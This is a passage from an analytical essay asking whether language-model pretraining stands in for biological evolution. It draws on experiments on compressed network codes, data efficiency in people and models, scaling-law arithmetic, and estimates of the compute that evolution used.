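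Patel credits Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist, with the argument that the loss functions matter more than the other settings. In an animal, these would include innate drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity. A good set of drives could take up very little of the genome and still shape everything the animal learns. Similarly, the program that trains a language model is much smaller than the weights it produces. The genome as Patel describes it is therefore much like the source code in Byrnes's analogy, and pretraining is more like growing up than like evolution.

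Pretrained weights contain knowledge that no newborn has, such as answers to trivia questions used to test GPT-3. Genomes may also pass on more than a way of learning. A genome's size limits how many neural connections it can list, but a short code can produce a large network without listing each one.

A short description can specify a large network by giving a wiring rule. Zador's simplest example connects each neuron to its four nearest neighbors, which specifies a grid of any size. A description can also start a learning process. Zador points out that the rules of Go, together with an instruction to find the network that plays best, specify a very complex network in a few words, but finding that network then takes an enormous amount of computing. Patel's account of inheritance relies on this kind of learning. A skill present at birth needs something more like the wiring rule.

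A genome is too small to hold a copy of an adult human brain or a leading language model, but 750 megabytes could hold a small, useful trained network. At 4 bits per weight, that is enough for 1.5 billion weights, as many as GPT-2 had. A real genome would have less room for a network because it also has to specify the rest of the body.

### Skills present at birth

Karpathy's example of a newborn zebra shows that a genome can provide a difficult skill with almost no practice. He agreed with Patel that DNA can't store the brain's individual weights, and said there must be some "miraculous compression", but he doesn't know how it works.

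Zador describes an experiment that separates inheritance from upbringing more clearly. Closely related species of deer mice dig tunnels of very different length and complexity. When mothers of one species raise pups of the other, the pups still grow up to dig burrows like those of their biological parents. But the experiment doesn't show what form the inherited information takes. The mice might inherit brain circuits for digging a particular burrow, or a drive to keep digging until the tunnel is long enough. The second possibility would fit Marblestone's emphasis on reward.

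Other behavior is harder to explain by reward, because it appears before the animal has had much chance to learn. Spiders are ready to hunt when they hatch. *Complex computation from developmental priors* gives the examples of mice reacting to looming objects and newly hatched turtles heading for the sea.

Many abilities combine inheritance and learning. When young rats first explore outside the nest, cells in their brains begin to respond to particular places and so form a map. The tendency to make such maps is innate, but each rat has to learn the map of its own surroundings. Similarly, monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces the first time they see them, but they still have to learn which face belongs to whom.

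Zador concludes that most animal behavior comes from the genome, not from clever learning algorithms. Training a network from random weights has to supply what an animal gets from both evolution and a lifetime of learning, so he thinks "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name for it as "supervised learning." His conclusion is more plausible for spiders than for people, who, he says, may spend more time learning than any other animal.

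These examples weaken the claim that evolution passes on only an algorithm. A mouse that reacts to a looming shape has inherited something useful about predators, whether or not one calls it knowledge. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes the genome as containing both innate priors and the mechanisms for learning, which seems more accurate than saying it contains only one or the other. But unlike pretraining, which can pass on a fact published last year, a genome can only pass on what was useful to many generations.

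### Generating a large network from a small one

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and colleagues (2024) tested whether a short code can specify a working network. They used a small network in place of the genome and a large one in place of the brain.

Each neuron in the large network has a label made of ones and zeros. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and calculates the strength of the connection between them. Doing this for every pair of connected neurons produces the large network. In the first experiment, the researchers trained the large network on 10,000 images of handwritten digits and then trained the small network to reproduce the resulting weights. They then used the small network to generate a new large network, and repeated the cycle 500 times.

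The table shows how well the generated networks did before any further training. Guessing would score 10 percent on either task.

| Task | Parameters in the large network | Compression | Score with no further training | Score of an ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| Color photographs | 1.4 million | 92 times | 76% | 89% |

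When the researchers shuffled the generated weights for the digit task, the score fell to chance. The small network must therefore have stored how the weights were arranged and not just their typical values.

The method also worked for reinforcement learning. In the video game BeamRider, a network compressed about 3,500-fold played nearly as well in its first game as a fully trained one. In another test, a simulated cheetah had to run as fast as possible. Ordinary training often produced odd solutions, such as sliding along upside down, but networks generated from a code about five times smaller made the cheetah run normally. When the researchers increased gravity by half, these networks adapted faster than copies of a fully trained network, apparently because they had no such solutions to unlearn.

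The inherited code improved the networks' starting ability more than their ability to learn. On the photographs, generated networks began with higher scores but improved no faster than an ordinary network that had reached the same score. The researchers also hoped that the small network would capture features useful for other tasks, but the results were mixed. A code from the photograph task helped a network learn to read house numbers as much as copying all the weights did, although the code was 92 times smaller. Using the code for only the first layer worked better than copying that layer, and the network reached 50 percent accuracy after 3.2 passes through the data instead of 4.8. But the code for the last two layers slowed learning, and the code for digits slightly slowed a network learning to recognize clothes.

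*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports similar benefits for recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. Compressed networks solved two kinds of task more efficiently than directly trained ones, and their advantage grew with network size and task difficulty.

Fitting the human brain's wiring into the genome would require about 600,000-fold compression by Zador's count, far more than any of these experiments achieved. The method may scale well, because the labels that identify neurons lengthen slowly as networks grow. Ten bits can distinguish about 1,000 neurons, and 37 bits can distinguish 100 billion. But nobody has shown that so little information can generate a network as capable as a brain.

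Shuvaev and colleagues also admit that their training method is biologically unrealistic. It writes what the large network has learned back into the small one, as if a parent's experience could rewrite its genes. The experiments therefore show that compact codes for skills exist, but they don't show whether natural selection could find them or how long that would take.

### Training a network to start with a prior

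A developer can also prepare a network to learn a whole family of tasks. McCoy and Griffiths wanted a network that could learn a language from a few examples, as people can (*Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, 2023). They started with a probability distribution over simple artificial languages, in which languages defined by shorter rules are more probable. One of these languages consists of AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on.

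They then drew languages at random from this distribution. For each one, they made a copy of the network, trained the copy on some example strings, and tested it on others. They used its errors to adjust the *original* network's starting weights. Over thousands of languages, this procedure looks for

the starting weights θ that minimize the average test error of copies trained from θ on a new language.

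Unlike in-context learning, the inner loop here changes the copy's weights, so it is more like an animal changing its synapses. McCoy and Griffiths call this "prior-training" to distinguish it from pretraining. The practice strings contain no English, so the network can't carry over any English vocabulary or facts about the world.

They tested the network on 56 artificial languages that it hadn't practiced on. It learned from roughly as few examples as a Bayesian program designed for such languages, while the same network with ordinary starting weights needed about ten times as many. The network took at most two and a half minutes to learn a language, while the Bayesian program took up to seven days. They then trained the network on 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to their children. It learned some features of English better than the ordinary network did, including recursion, in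 which one phrase contains another of the same kind.

Other researchers doubt that the network acquired a Bayesian prior. Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz called the conclusion premature in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* (2025). *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) argues that the procedure only gives the network a good starting point. A learner with a true prior always weighs it against the data, so the prior keeps its influence however long the learner studies the same data. Good starting weights can lose their influence as training changes them.

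In the original experiments, the network made only 6 to 15 passes over a small set of examples. When Well and colleagues trained it for 55 passes, it did better on the examples it had seen but worse on new strings, which suggests that it was memorizing. They also object that McCoy and Griffiths scored the network on only the 25 most common strings in each language. In one language, every string has some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After 1,000 examples, the network had a perfect score on the common strings, but it predicted the end of the string correctly only for strings with up to 38 As. The Bayesian program had learned the rule and could handle any number of As.

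The network learned something general, since the longest training string had only 16 As. But Well and colleagues' results matter for the comparison with evolution. People go on learning for decades, so an inherited advantage that lasts only through brief training is a poor counterpart of whatever a genome provides. The method also doesn't save storage. A short set of rules defines the family of languages, but the network stores what it gained from them in more than ten million weights.

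### Pretraining without knowledge

Researchers can investigate whether Karpathy's "cognitive core" is separable from a model's knowledge by starting training with data that contains no facts to memorize.

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, tried this with cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all change at once, each according to the cells around it. Their grid was 12 by 12, and each cell had one of ten states. For every training sequence, they created a new update rule by giving a tiny neural network random weights. They threw out patterns that were too simple and turned the rest into tokens. To predict the next token, a model has to work out the hidden rule from the earlier grids.

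They trained models on 164 million of these tokens and then on ordinary text, math or code. Models with 400 million to 3 billion weights generally ended up with 4 to 6 percent lower perplexity than models trained only on the ordinary data. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses among, so lower is better. The models trained on both also needed less data to reach the other models' final scores, learning 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast. In the largest run, the automata made up only about one token in 600.

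The researchers also gave some models an extra 1.6 billion tokens of web text at the start instead of the automata. Even with a tenth as many tokens, the automata worked better, with perplexity about 5 percent lower than for the better of the two kinds of web text. Every model then trained on billions of tokens of ordinary data, so a bit more text at the start probably added little that was new, and the result doesn't show that automata can replace human writing. The gains on reasoning tests were uneven. With 32 attempts per problem, the share of grade-school math problems solved rose from 36.6 to 37.9 percent. On a broader set of reasoning tasks, the score with four attempts rose from 25.9 to 36.5 percent.

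Resetting different parts of the network after the automata stage showed that the benefit was stored mostly in the attention layers. For web text, keeping what the other layers had learned made the models worse. Training on automata also produced many more attention components that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token, a step in copying a pattern from the context.

This is some of the best evidence that a cognitive core is at least partly separable from knowledge. It suggests that pretraining is useful partly because it gives a model general practice at finding rules, and that a model can get this practice without reading anything. The random rules come from a short program, which would easily fit in a genome. But the largest model had only 3 billion weights, and the experiment shows only that models learn text better after this practice, not how much knowledge one can remove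 from a leading model without harming its reasoning. Some reasoning surely depends on knowledge, since a person who knows no chemistry can't find the mistake in a chemist's argument.

### How quickly selection adds information

The size of a genome limits how much evolution can pass on, and natural selection might also be too slow to fill the genome. If half of each generation survives to breed, selection provides one bit of information per generation. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, two parents have 16 children, of whom two survive, which gives log₂(16/2) = 3 bits per generation.

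The geneticist Motoo Kimura made a more careful estimate, which he published as *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961). He assumed that a population pays a cost in survival and reproduction while better versions of genes replace older ones. If L is this cost per generation, the information gained is

L / ln 2 = 0.199 / 0.693 ≈ 0.29 bits per generation.

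He estimated that animals had gained about 10⁸ bits in this way in the 500 million years since the Cambrian period began. At 0.29 bits per generation, that would take about 340 million generations, or one every year and a half. The estimate assumes that this rate and the generation time stayed about the same throughout, and it leaves out the information genomes already contained at the start. The 10⁸ bits equal 12.5 megabytes, about one-sixtieth of what the human genome can hold.

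Kimura's rate may be much too low for animals that reproduce sexually. In a chapter of his 2003 textbook on information theory, the physicist David MacKay argued that a population can gain only about one bit per generation from mutation alone, but around √G bits when parents mix their genes, where G is the size of the genome in bits. For the human genome, this gives

√(6 × 10⁹) ≈ 77,000 bits per generation,

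enough to fill the genome in less than 100,000 generations. MacKay's model assumes that each gene adds to or subtracts from fitness independently, so a child can inherit many improvements at once and benefit from all of them. Real genes often depend on one another, which could make the true rate far lower.

Later work makes a fixed limit of a few bits look doubtful. Yudkowsky added a note to his essay saying that a simulation of sexual reproduction did not match his result. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) proves a general limit on the rate and finds that selection is most efficient when it acts weakly at many places in the genome. Many traits do depend on large numbers of genes with small effects.

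A training run takes in information much faster than selection does at Kimura's rate. Ord estimates that pretraining provides at most about 3 bits per token, so a model could receive 10⁸ bits from about 33 million tokens. GPT-3 trained on 9,000 times as many. Even the pass-or-fail rewards in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training provided up to 5.3 million bits, which selection would take 18 million generations to add at Kimura's rate. However, much of the information in text is trivial, while the information that selection adds to a genome has helped animals survive.

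### What "compressed" can mean

The weights of Llama 3 take up 190 times as much space as a human genome, so pretraining is not a compressed version of evolution in the sense of producing a smaller result. The weights are, however, a compressed version of the text they were trained on. At about four bytes per token, that text would fill 60 terabytes, over 400 times as much space as the weights.

"Compressed" could also mean that the process is shorter. Pretraining takes months and perhaps a million weight updates, compared with the 340 million generations implied by Kimura's estimate. Some of that speed comes from running thousands of chips at once, which saves time without reducing computation.

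For forecasts, the most important sense of "compressed" is that the process takes less computation. A process with a smaller result doesn't necessarily take less. Shuvaev and colleagues had to train a second network to compress the first, and McCoy and Griffiths trained on thousands of practice languages so that each new one would require fewer examples. By Cotra's estimate, evolution used far more computation than pretraining does, but we can't tell from the size of a genome or a model whether pretraining supplies everything a machine would otherwise need from evolution.

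## Whether evolution explains why models need more data than people

Another way to look for what evolution supplied is to compare how much data people and models need. People have much better sample efficiency, meaning that they reach a given level of performance with less data. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour. With 16 waking hours a day, that gives

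2,000 words × 16 hours × 365 days × 18 years ≈ 210 million words

by adulthood, which he rounds to 200 million. He puts the training data of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

| Training text | Tokens | Multiple of a person's 200 million words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 300 billion | 1,500 |
| Llama 3 | 15 trillion | 75,000 |
| A model towards the top of Patel's range | 200 trillion | 1,000,000 |

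The human figure is rough. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) cites measurements of 2 to 7 million words of speech a year, or 36 to 126 million by age 18. That range would make the ratios up to six times larger. Cotra counted only 100 lifetimes of reading for GPT-3 because she assumed a person would take in words nonstop for 32 years.

A common reply is that evolution was humanity's pretraining, so comparing a child with a network that starts from random weights is unfair. If that is right, people should learn much more slowly when they can't use what they already know. A pretrained model should also pick up new skills about as fast as a person does, because pretraining would already have made up for the evolution it lacked.

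### What people bring to an unfamiliar game

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) had people play a simple game without instructions. The character climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a monster, picks up a key and reaches a door. The researchers then made versions that hid different kinds of visual cue but kept the same layout and goal. A new group of 120 people, recruited online, played each version.

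| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Plain blocks in place of objects and ladders | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Textured background that hides which surfaces are usable | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading objects, such as ice cream in place of spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Textured background, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks hidden among many decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
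| All of these cues masked together | 20 | 40 |

In the last version, players moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorizing the game. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25.

Dubey and colleagues also tested a reinforcement-learning agent with an added reward for curiosity. It played a smaller game because the full one was too hard. Hiding what the objects were, where they were or which surfaces were usable made no significant difference to its speed, but it needed nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked alike. This is probably because its network applied the same pattern detectors across the whole screen, which built in an assumption about similarity.

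Much of people's speed therefore comes from what they already know, so comparing them with a blank network exaggerates how well they learn. Even with the cues masked, people still need far fewer inputs than the agent. They made about 3,000 inputs a minute in the small game. At that rate, they would make 60,000 in 20 minutes, whereas the agent needed about 4 million to solve that easier game.

Some of this remaining gap must also come from prior knowledge, because the players still knew that things fall and that the left arrow key moves a character left. Reversing the keys, or turning the whole screen on its side, raised the average time to about three minutes. The researchers also built a version that masked the visual cues, reversed gravity and scrambled the keys. They could hardly finish it themselves, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

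The experiment can't show how much of this knowledge evolved, because every player had both a human genome and years of experience. People must learn that keys open doors. Knowledge that appears earliest in life is a better candidate for an evolved prior. Infants expect objects to move as connected wholes by about two months, begin grouping things by similarity at three to five months, and quickly recognize particular objects at 18 to 24 months. Dubey and colleagues point out that the knowledge infants gain earlier also mattered more in their game. The most useful knowledge was therefore the most likely to be innate, although a two-month-old has already spent several hundred hours looking around.

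It matters which source is responsible, because childhood experience is part of a person's data and evolution is not. Childhood can explain why a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, but not why childhood itself takes so little data. Patel counts all 16 years of the teenager's experience and still finds that Waymo and Tesla have needed a thousand to ten thousand times as much data for their self-driving cars.

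Programmers can also supply the prior by hand. Pedro Tsividis and colleagues (2021) gave a program basic notions of objects, physics, agents and goals, and it learned Atari-style games nearly as efficiently as people. This suggests that, in a simple world, good assumptions can make up for most of the difference in how much data programs and people need. The program did not use deep learning, so the result doesn't show how a neural network could acquire such notions.

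### Grammar from a child's share of words

Researchers can test the evolutionary explanation more directly by training a network on only as many words as a child hears. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition first held in 2023, limits entrants to 10 million or 100 million words. A child hears roughly 10 million words in the first two to five years, and 100 million is a generous estimate of the total by the start of adolescence. The networks begin with random weights, so they inherit nothing about language except whatever their design favors.

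Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) review the results in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*. The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail. A model passes an item if it assigns a higher probability to the correct sentence, so guessing would score 50 percent. The best model in the review scored 81 percent after training on 10 million words and 86 percent after training on 100 million. Individual people score close to 90 percent, and the combined judgment of 20 people scores 96 percent.

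A network without an inherited grammar can therefore come fairly close to an adult on this test with a human amount of text. Most of the extra data in the 75,000-fold ratio must be needed for something other than basic grammar. Most of the models did have an advantage over children because they went through their text several times, often ten. The best ones also learned partly by filling in missing words using the text on both sides. A model trained only to predict the next word, as GPT-3 was, reached 75 percent with 100 million words.

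The models did much worse on rules that linguists have long suspected children are born predisposed to find. To turn "The boy who is hungry is smiling" into a question, a speaker moves the second "is" to the front. Moving the first one would produce "Is the boy who hungry is smiling?" Models trained on up to 50 million words hardly beat chance on forming questions, and extra text within that range did not help. Noam Chomsky's followers argue that children hear too few examples to work out such rules without innate constraints. Bazin and colleagues conclude that the models' results neither refute that argument nor prove that the constraints are necessary. Still, if evolution has given people any specific help with grammar, it may well be with rules like these.

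Making training more like childhood has not brought consistent gains. Ordering the text from simple to complex rarely helped, and models trained on transcripts of conversations with children scored the same on BLiMP as models trained on an equal amount of Wikipedia.

Warstadt and colleagues report that the first winners outperformed Llama 2, which Meta trained on trillions of tokens. But the comparison used the challenge's own tests of grammar and language understanding, which cover a small part of what people use large models for.

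The BabyLM organizers looked into testing the models with prompts instead of fine-tuning them for each task, but concluded that training on so little text doesn't produce robust in-context learning (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*). They cite earlier work in which the attention components needed for it developed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, or 12 to 25 times the words a person meets by adulthood. The amount of text a child encounters thus seems to be enough for much of grammar but not for the general learning ability that Patel compares with what evolution produced. The threshold probably depends on the kind of data, since Lee and colleagues got more of these components by starting with only 164 million tokens of cellular automata.

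### The data needed for each further skill

The objection Patel raised with Amodei about training environments also applies to data. He writes that even if the trillions of tokens in pretraining only make up for evolution, a pretrained model still needs 100 professors to learn another programming language, unlike an educated person.

This is a serious objection to the idea that pretraining has fully made up for evolution, but a weaker one to the idea that evolution explains why people need less data. Pretraining may have supplied only some of the priors people are born with, in which case the model would need extra data each time it learned a skill that depends on the missing ones.

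Patel's evidence is also mostly about what companies buy, and, as with training environments, they may have good reason to buy more than their models need. Pretrained models sometimes learn from very little. The mixed method of Cai and colleagues, for instance, used a teacher's solutions to only about twenty problems. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2026), by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, mentions a model that learned an unfamiliar language from a book. Gwern thinks that, when the comparison is fair, networks learn from small amounts of data about as well as people do.

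Patel doesn't cite an experiment that measures the gap for a single skill. Such an experiment could give people and a pretrained model the same few lessons in a skill new to both, then compare them on unfamiliar problems weeks later. The delay would matter because in-context learning doesn't last.

### Whether the senses make up the difference

Children also see, hear and touch things, and none of this appears in a count of words. The AI researcher Yann LeCun estimated in 2024 how much visual data a four-year-old has received:

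2 × 10⁶ optic-nerve fibers × 10 bytes/s × 16,000 waking hours ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes.

Ten trillion tokens of text, at two bytes each, take up 2 × 10¹³ bytes. By this count, the child has received over 50 times as much data as the model.

A recalculation in 2026 lowered the estimate. Measurements of guinea-pig retinas suggest that each fiber carries about 10 bits a second, an eighth of LeCun's figure. The two eyes also see mostly the same things, so the second adds perhaps 20 percent. Up to age 12, or about 2 × 10⁸ waking seconds, this gives

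10⁶ fibers × 10 bits/s × 1.2 × (2 × 10⁸ s) = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits.

The largest text collections that developers of open models have disclosed contain about 40 trillion tokens. They take up 6.4 × 10¹⁴ bits of storage but hold about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits of information, if each token provides 4 bits. The child's visual input is therefore 4 to 15 times as large as the text.

Even the lower figure includes a lot of repetition, because what a child sees changes little from one moment to the next. Gwern argues that an image contains a few hundred or a few thousand tokens of real content. Patel allows tens to hundreds of billions of tokens for everything a person senses before adulthood. At 4 bits per token, the retinal estimate comes to 600 trillion tokens, thousands of times more. Nobody has a good way to choose between these figures, but the choice greatly affects the comparison with models. Even at 100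 billion tokens, within Patel's range, Llama 3's training data is 150 times a person's data rather than 75,000 times.

Patel's main reply is that blind and deaf people miss much of this sensory input but have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Deaf people who communicate by signing and reading also take in far fewer than 200 million words. Byrnes adds the case of deafblind people, and believes vision accounts for more than 99 percent of the sensory data reaching the brain. These cases are good evidence that intelligence doesn't require hundreds of terabytes of visual input. They don't show that sensory experience is unnecessary, because a blind child still handles objects, moves among them and learns what happens when they fall.

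So far, adding other kinds of data has not made language models much more data-efficient. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) introduced a collection of images paired with text, but according to Charpentier and colleagues, none of that year's entries beat the organizers' own image-and-text models. Gwern observes that training on robot data hasn't improved models at other tasks, though language pretraining has helped robots. But captioned pictures and robot recordings capture little of what a child experiences, so these results are only modest evidence against the sensory explanation.

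### How much a larger brain could save

If one synapse is worth one weight, the brain's 100 trillion synapses make it about 20 times larger than a leading model with 5 trillion weights, and larger models do learn more from each token. A formula from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, by Hoffmann and colleagues, gives an idea of how much this could explain. It expresses a model's loss L as

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ,

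where N and D are parameters and training tokens, as before. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The next term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the last is the penalty for having too little data. The researchers fitted the constants to several hundred training runs and found α ≈ 0.34 and β ≈ 0.28.

For a fixed amount of training compute (6 × N × D), calculus gives the lowest loss when

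α × A/Nᵅ = β × B/Dᵝ.

The penalty for size is then 0.28/0.34 ≈ 0.82 times the penalty for data, so the two add up to 1.82 × B/Dᵝ. With unlimited parameters, the penalty for size disappears. A smaller dataset D′ can then reach the same loss if

B/D′ᵝ = 1.82 × B/Dᵝ,

which gives

D/D′ = 1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5.

Unlimited parameters would therefore cut the data needed by a factor of only about nine. Patel makes the same argument without the algebra and puts the factor at about ten. Besiroglu and colleagues corrected the constants in 2024, and their values give about seven. All three estimates are tiny compared with the 75,000-fold gap.

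The calculation assumes that the original model had the best balance of size and data. Companies often train smaller models on extra text because they are cheaper to run, and these models would gain more from being larger. For the 70-billion-weight Llama 3, the saving would be about 12-fold with the original constants and 33-fold with the corrected ones. Size may explain more in driving, where the model has to fit in the car. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion weights at 4 bits each. The brain has about 3,000 times as many synapses.

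The formula also comes from models with no more than about 16 billion weights, trained on at least 5 billion tokens, so applying it to a brain and 200 million words is a long extrapolation. It describes training that uses each text about once, but repeating text up to four times works almost as well as training on the same amount of new text, which reduces the data needed a little more.

Finally, the calculation compares models at equal loss, which is a poor measure of human ability. Gwern notes that even GPT-2 seems to predict the next token better than people, although people are far better at most tasks that require understanding. A person might learn chemistry from a single textbook without ever matching a large model's loss.

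### A different way of training large networks

Gwern agrees that size is important but thinks the usual formulas don't apply to brains, because brains train differently. In Gwern's view, ordinary training moves a network in small steps to the nearest set of weights that predicts well, and those weights often rely on memorized facts and shortcuts. Gwern suggests that brains, which are enormous for the amount of data they receive, learn through larger, more disruptive changes that eventually lead to more general solutions.

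To imitate this, Gwern would train a model with 10 to 100 trillion weights on a small, diverse collection of about 100 million words. The training program would repeatedly raise and lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. Each rise would "catapult" the model out of a solution based on memorization, and each fall would let it settle into a better one. Small networks sometimes make a similar change, known as grokking. For example, a network that has memorized the answers to a set of arithmetic problems may start to solve new ones after much more training.

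The proposal would explain why people forget nearly all of early childhood, can't recite most of what they read, and develop in spurts with periods of strange mistakes. If Gwern is right, evolution gave people a large brain and a way of training it, and inherited knowledge is a small part of their advantage over models.

But Gwern built the theory around these facts, so they can't also be used to test it, and the essay is openly speculative. Gwern knows of essentially no research on models with more than 10 trillion weights. He suggests starting with small models and arithmetic, and looking for a training schedule that speeds up improvement on the hardest problems. By the 6 × N × D rule, a full-size attempt with 100 trillion weights and 100 million tokens would take 6 × 10²² FLOP for each pass through the text, only a fifth of GPT-3's training compute. However, storing the weights would take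 200 terabytes, and finding the right schedule might require many failed runs.

### Missing algorithms

Byrnes thinks the brain uses a learning algorithm that AI researchers haven't found. He accepts that a teenager's driving lessons are not comparable with all of Waymo's data, since the teenager also has a lifetime of experience. He therefore proposes a fairer test, in which developers take any general learning algorithm they know of, give it the equivalent of 18 years of exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then give it 30 hours of driving practice. Byrnes is sure that it would not drive as well as a person, because a company would already have done this if it worked. But the method could work and still be unused, because the resulting model might be too expensive to train or too big for a car's computer.

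One likely ingredient of data efficiency is a learned model of the world in which an agent can try out actions before taking them. EfficientZero V2, a 2024 game-playing system that plans this way, beat the human reference score on 15 of 26 Atari games after the equivalent of about two hours of play on each. It did very badly where finding rare rewards took long exploration, scoring about 100 in Private Eye against nearly 70,000 for people. Better algorithms can save a lot of data when feedback is frequent, but when it is rare, people probably benefit from the kind of prior knowledge that Dubey and colleagues masked.

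Byrnes doesn't think such systems have matched human efficiency, even where they win. They learn more from each real game by practicing in imagination, and he would count that practice, just as he counts AlphaZero's millions of games against itself. People can also rehearse in their heads, but they pay little attention to their surroundings while they do it, so this leaves less time for new experience.

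If people need less data because the brain runs a better learning algorithm, the explanation is still evolutionary, because evolution produced that algorithm. What developers have to replace, though, depends on where the advantage comes from. Pretraining could make up for much of an advantage that came from inherited knowledge, because human writing contains a great deal of what people know. But writing contains no record of how the brain changes its synapses, so if most of the advantage lies there, a model could be trained on everything people have written and still need far more examples than a person to learn a new skill.

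## Whether training on human text avoids the cost of evolution

Human writing doesn't record how the brain changes its synapses, but developers may be able to do without that information. They need a machine that learns well enough, by whatever method. Trask claims that imitating people provides one and spares developers most of the computation that evolution used. His claim combines several steps, which are easier to check separately:

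1. The evolution anchor is the cost of a blind search for a general learner.
2. That search produced the people who wrote the training text, so the text carries information about how capable learners think.
3. A model that learns to predict the text recovers enough of this information to become a general learner itself.
4. Such a model can go on to do things that nobody has written down.

If all of this is true, developers can build a transformative model without a search on evolution's scale.

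### What a rerun of evolution would cost

The philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec have argued that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers should be able to do so before long. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that evolution's success might show either that the problem isn't very hard, whatever method engineers use, or that engineers could run an evolutionary search of their own, given fast enough computers. Cotra's anchor is an estimate of how much computation that search would take.

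Shulman and Bostrom had made their own estimate eight years before hers. They counted 10¹⁹ insects, gave each the 10⁵ neurons of a fruit fly, and multiplied by ten to allow for all other animals. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP/s, so a billion years of evolution comes to

10²⁵ neurons × 10³ FLOP/s × (3 × 10¹⁶ s) = 3 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP,

or 3,000 times Cotra's figure. More detailed neuron models would raise the total by up to seven orders of magnitude, and more abstract ones would lower it by two or three. Shulman and Bostrom give a wider range, from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s for a computer that finishes the job in a year. The bottom of this range looks like a slip, since their cheapest neuron model works out at 10³⁴ FLOP/s. With that correction, their lowest total is about 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP, close to Cotra's.

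All these figures cover only neurons. A neuron's activity depends on what the animal senses, so a rerun of evolution would also have to simulate the animal's surroundings. The forecaster Nuño Sempere raised this objection to Cotra's report. Ahuja and Schmidt tried to develop it but found it hard to make progress, because nobody knows how detailed the simulated surroundings would have to be.

Some arithmetic shows how much depends on the level of detail. Suppose the simulated world took as much computation as the nervous systems in it, or 10²⁵ FLOP/s. That would only double Cotra's total. Spread over the Earth's surface, it would provide about 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s for every square of 10 by 10 meters, roughly the speed of a cheap graphics card. But if each of Cotra's 10²¹ worms needed 10¹¹ FLOP/s for its own patch of soil, the total would be

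10²¹ worms × 10¹¹ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ s = 10⁴⁸ FLOP,

ten million times her estimate.

Cotra thought that running the learner would probably take more computation than simulating its environment. She noted that game-playing programs and the games they play need roughly similar amounts. Shulman and Bostrom also doubt that engineers would have to copy nature closely. An environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably work better than a simulated natural one, and a short test of an animal's ability could replace a simulation of its whole life.

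Ahuja and Schmidt's sunlight-based ceiling of 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP assumes the energy efficiency of the whole human body. At the brain's efficiency, it would be 6 × 10⁴⁰. An earlier version of the calculation used the theoretical minimum energy for computing, which put the ceiling four to six orders of magnitude higher. The method gives an upper limit on how much computing animals can have done, but it doesn't address Sempere's objection, because simulating a splash of water takes arithmetic that no animal performed.

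Evolution, on the other hand, is wasteful. Besides the inefficiencies Cotra lists, Shulman and Bostrom mention that much of selection acts on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as immune defenses against evolving parasites. Intelligence also uses energy and delays maturity, so selection often works against it, especially where animals die too young to benefit from learning. Mutations that are always lethal also keep recurring. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes adds that early humans were held back because the ability to share ideas and the ability to absorb them were each useless unless other people had the other one. A machine built today avoids this problem because it starts out in a culture full of ideas.

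Engineers could avoid most of this waste, but Shulman and Bostrom say no one knows whether the saving would be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. A saving of 25 orders can't apply to Cotra's figure, because it would leave 10¹⁶ FLOP, which a graphics card can do in a few minutes. Applied to the top of Shulman and Bostrom's own range, the same saving would leave about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to the estimate for Grok 4. The anchor could therefore be far too high or far too low as an estimate of the compute an evolutionary search would need. It is better evidence that the search would be enormous if engineers ran it the way nature did.

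### Why evolution's success may mislead

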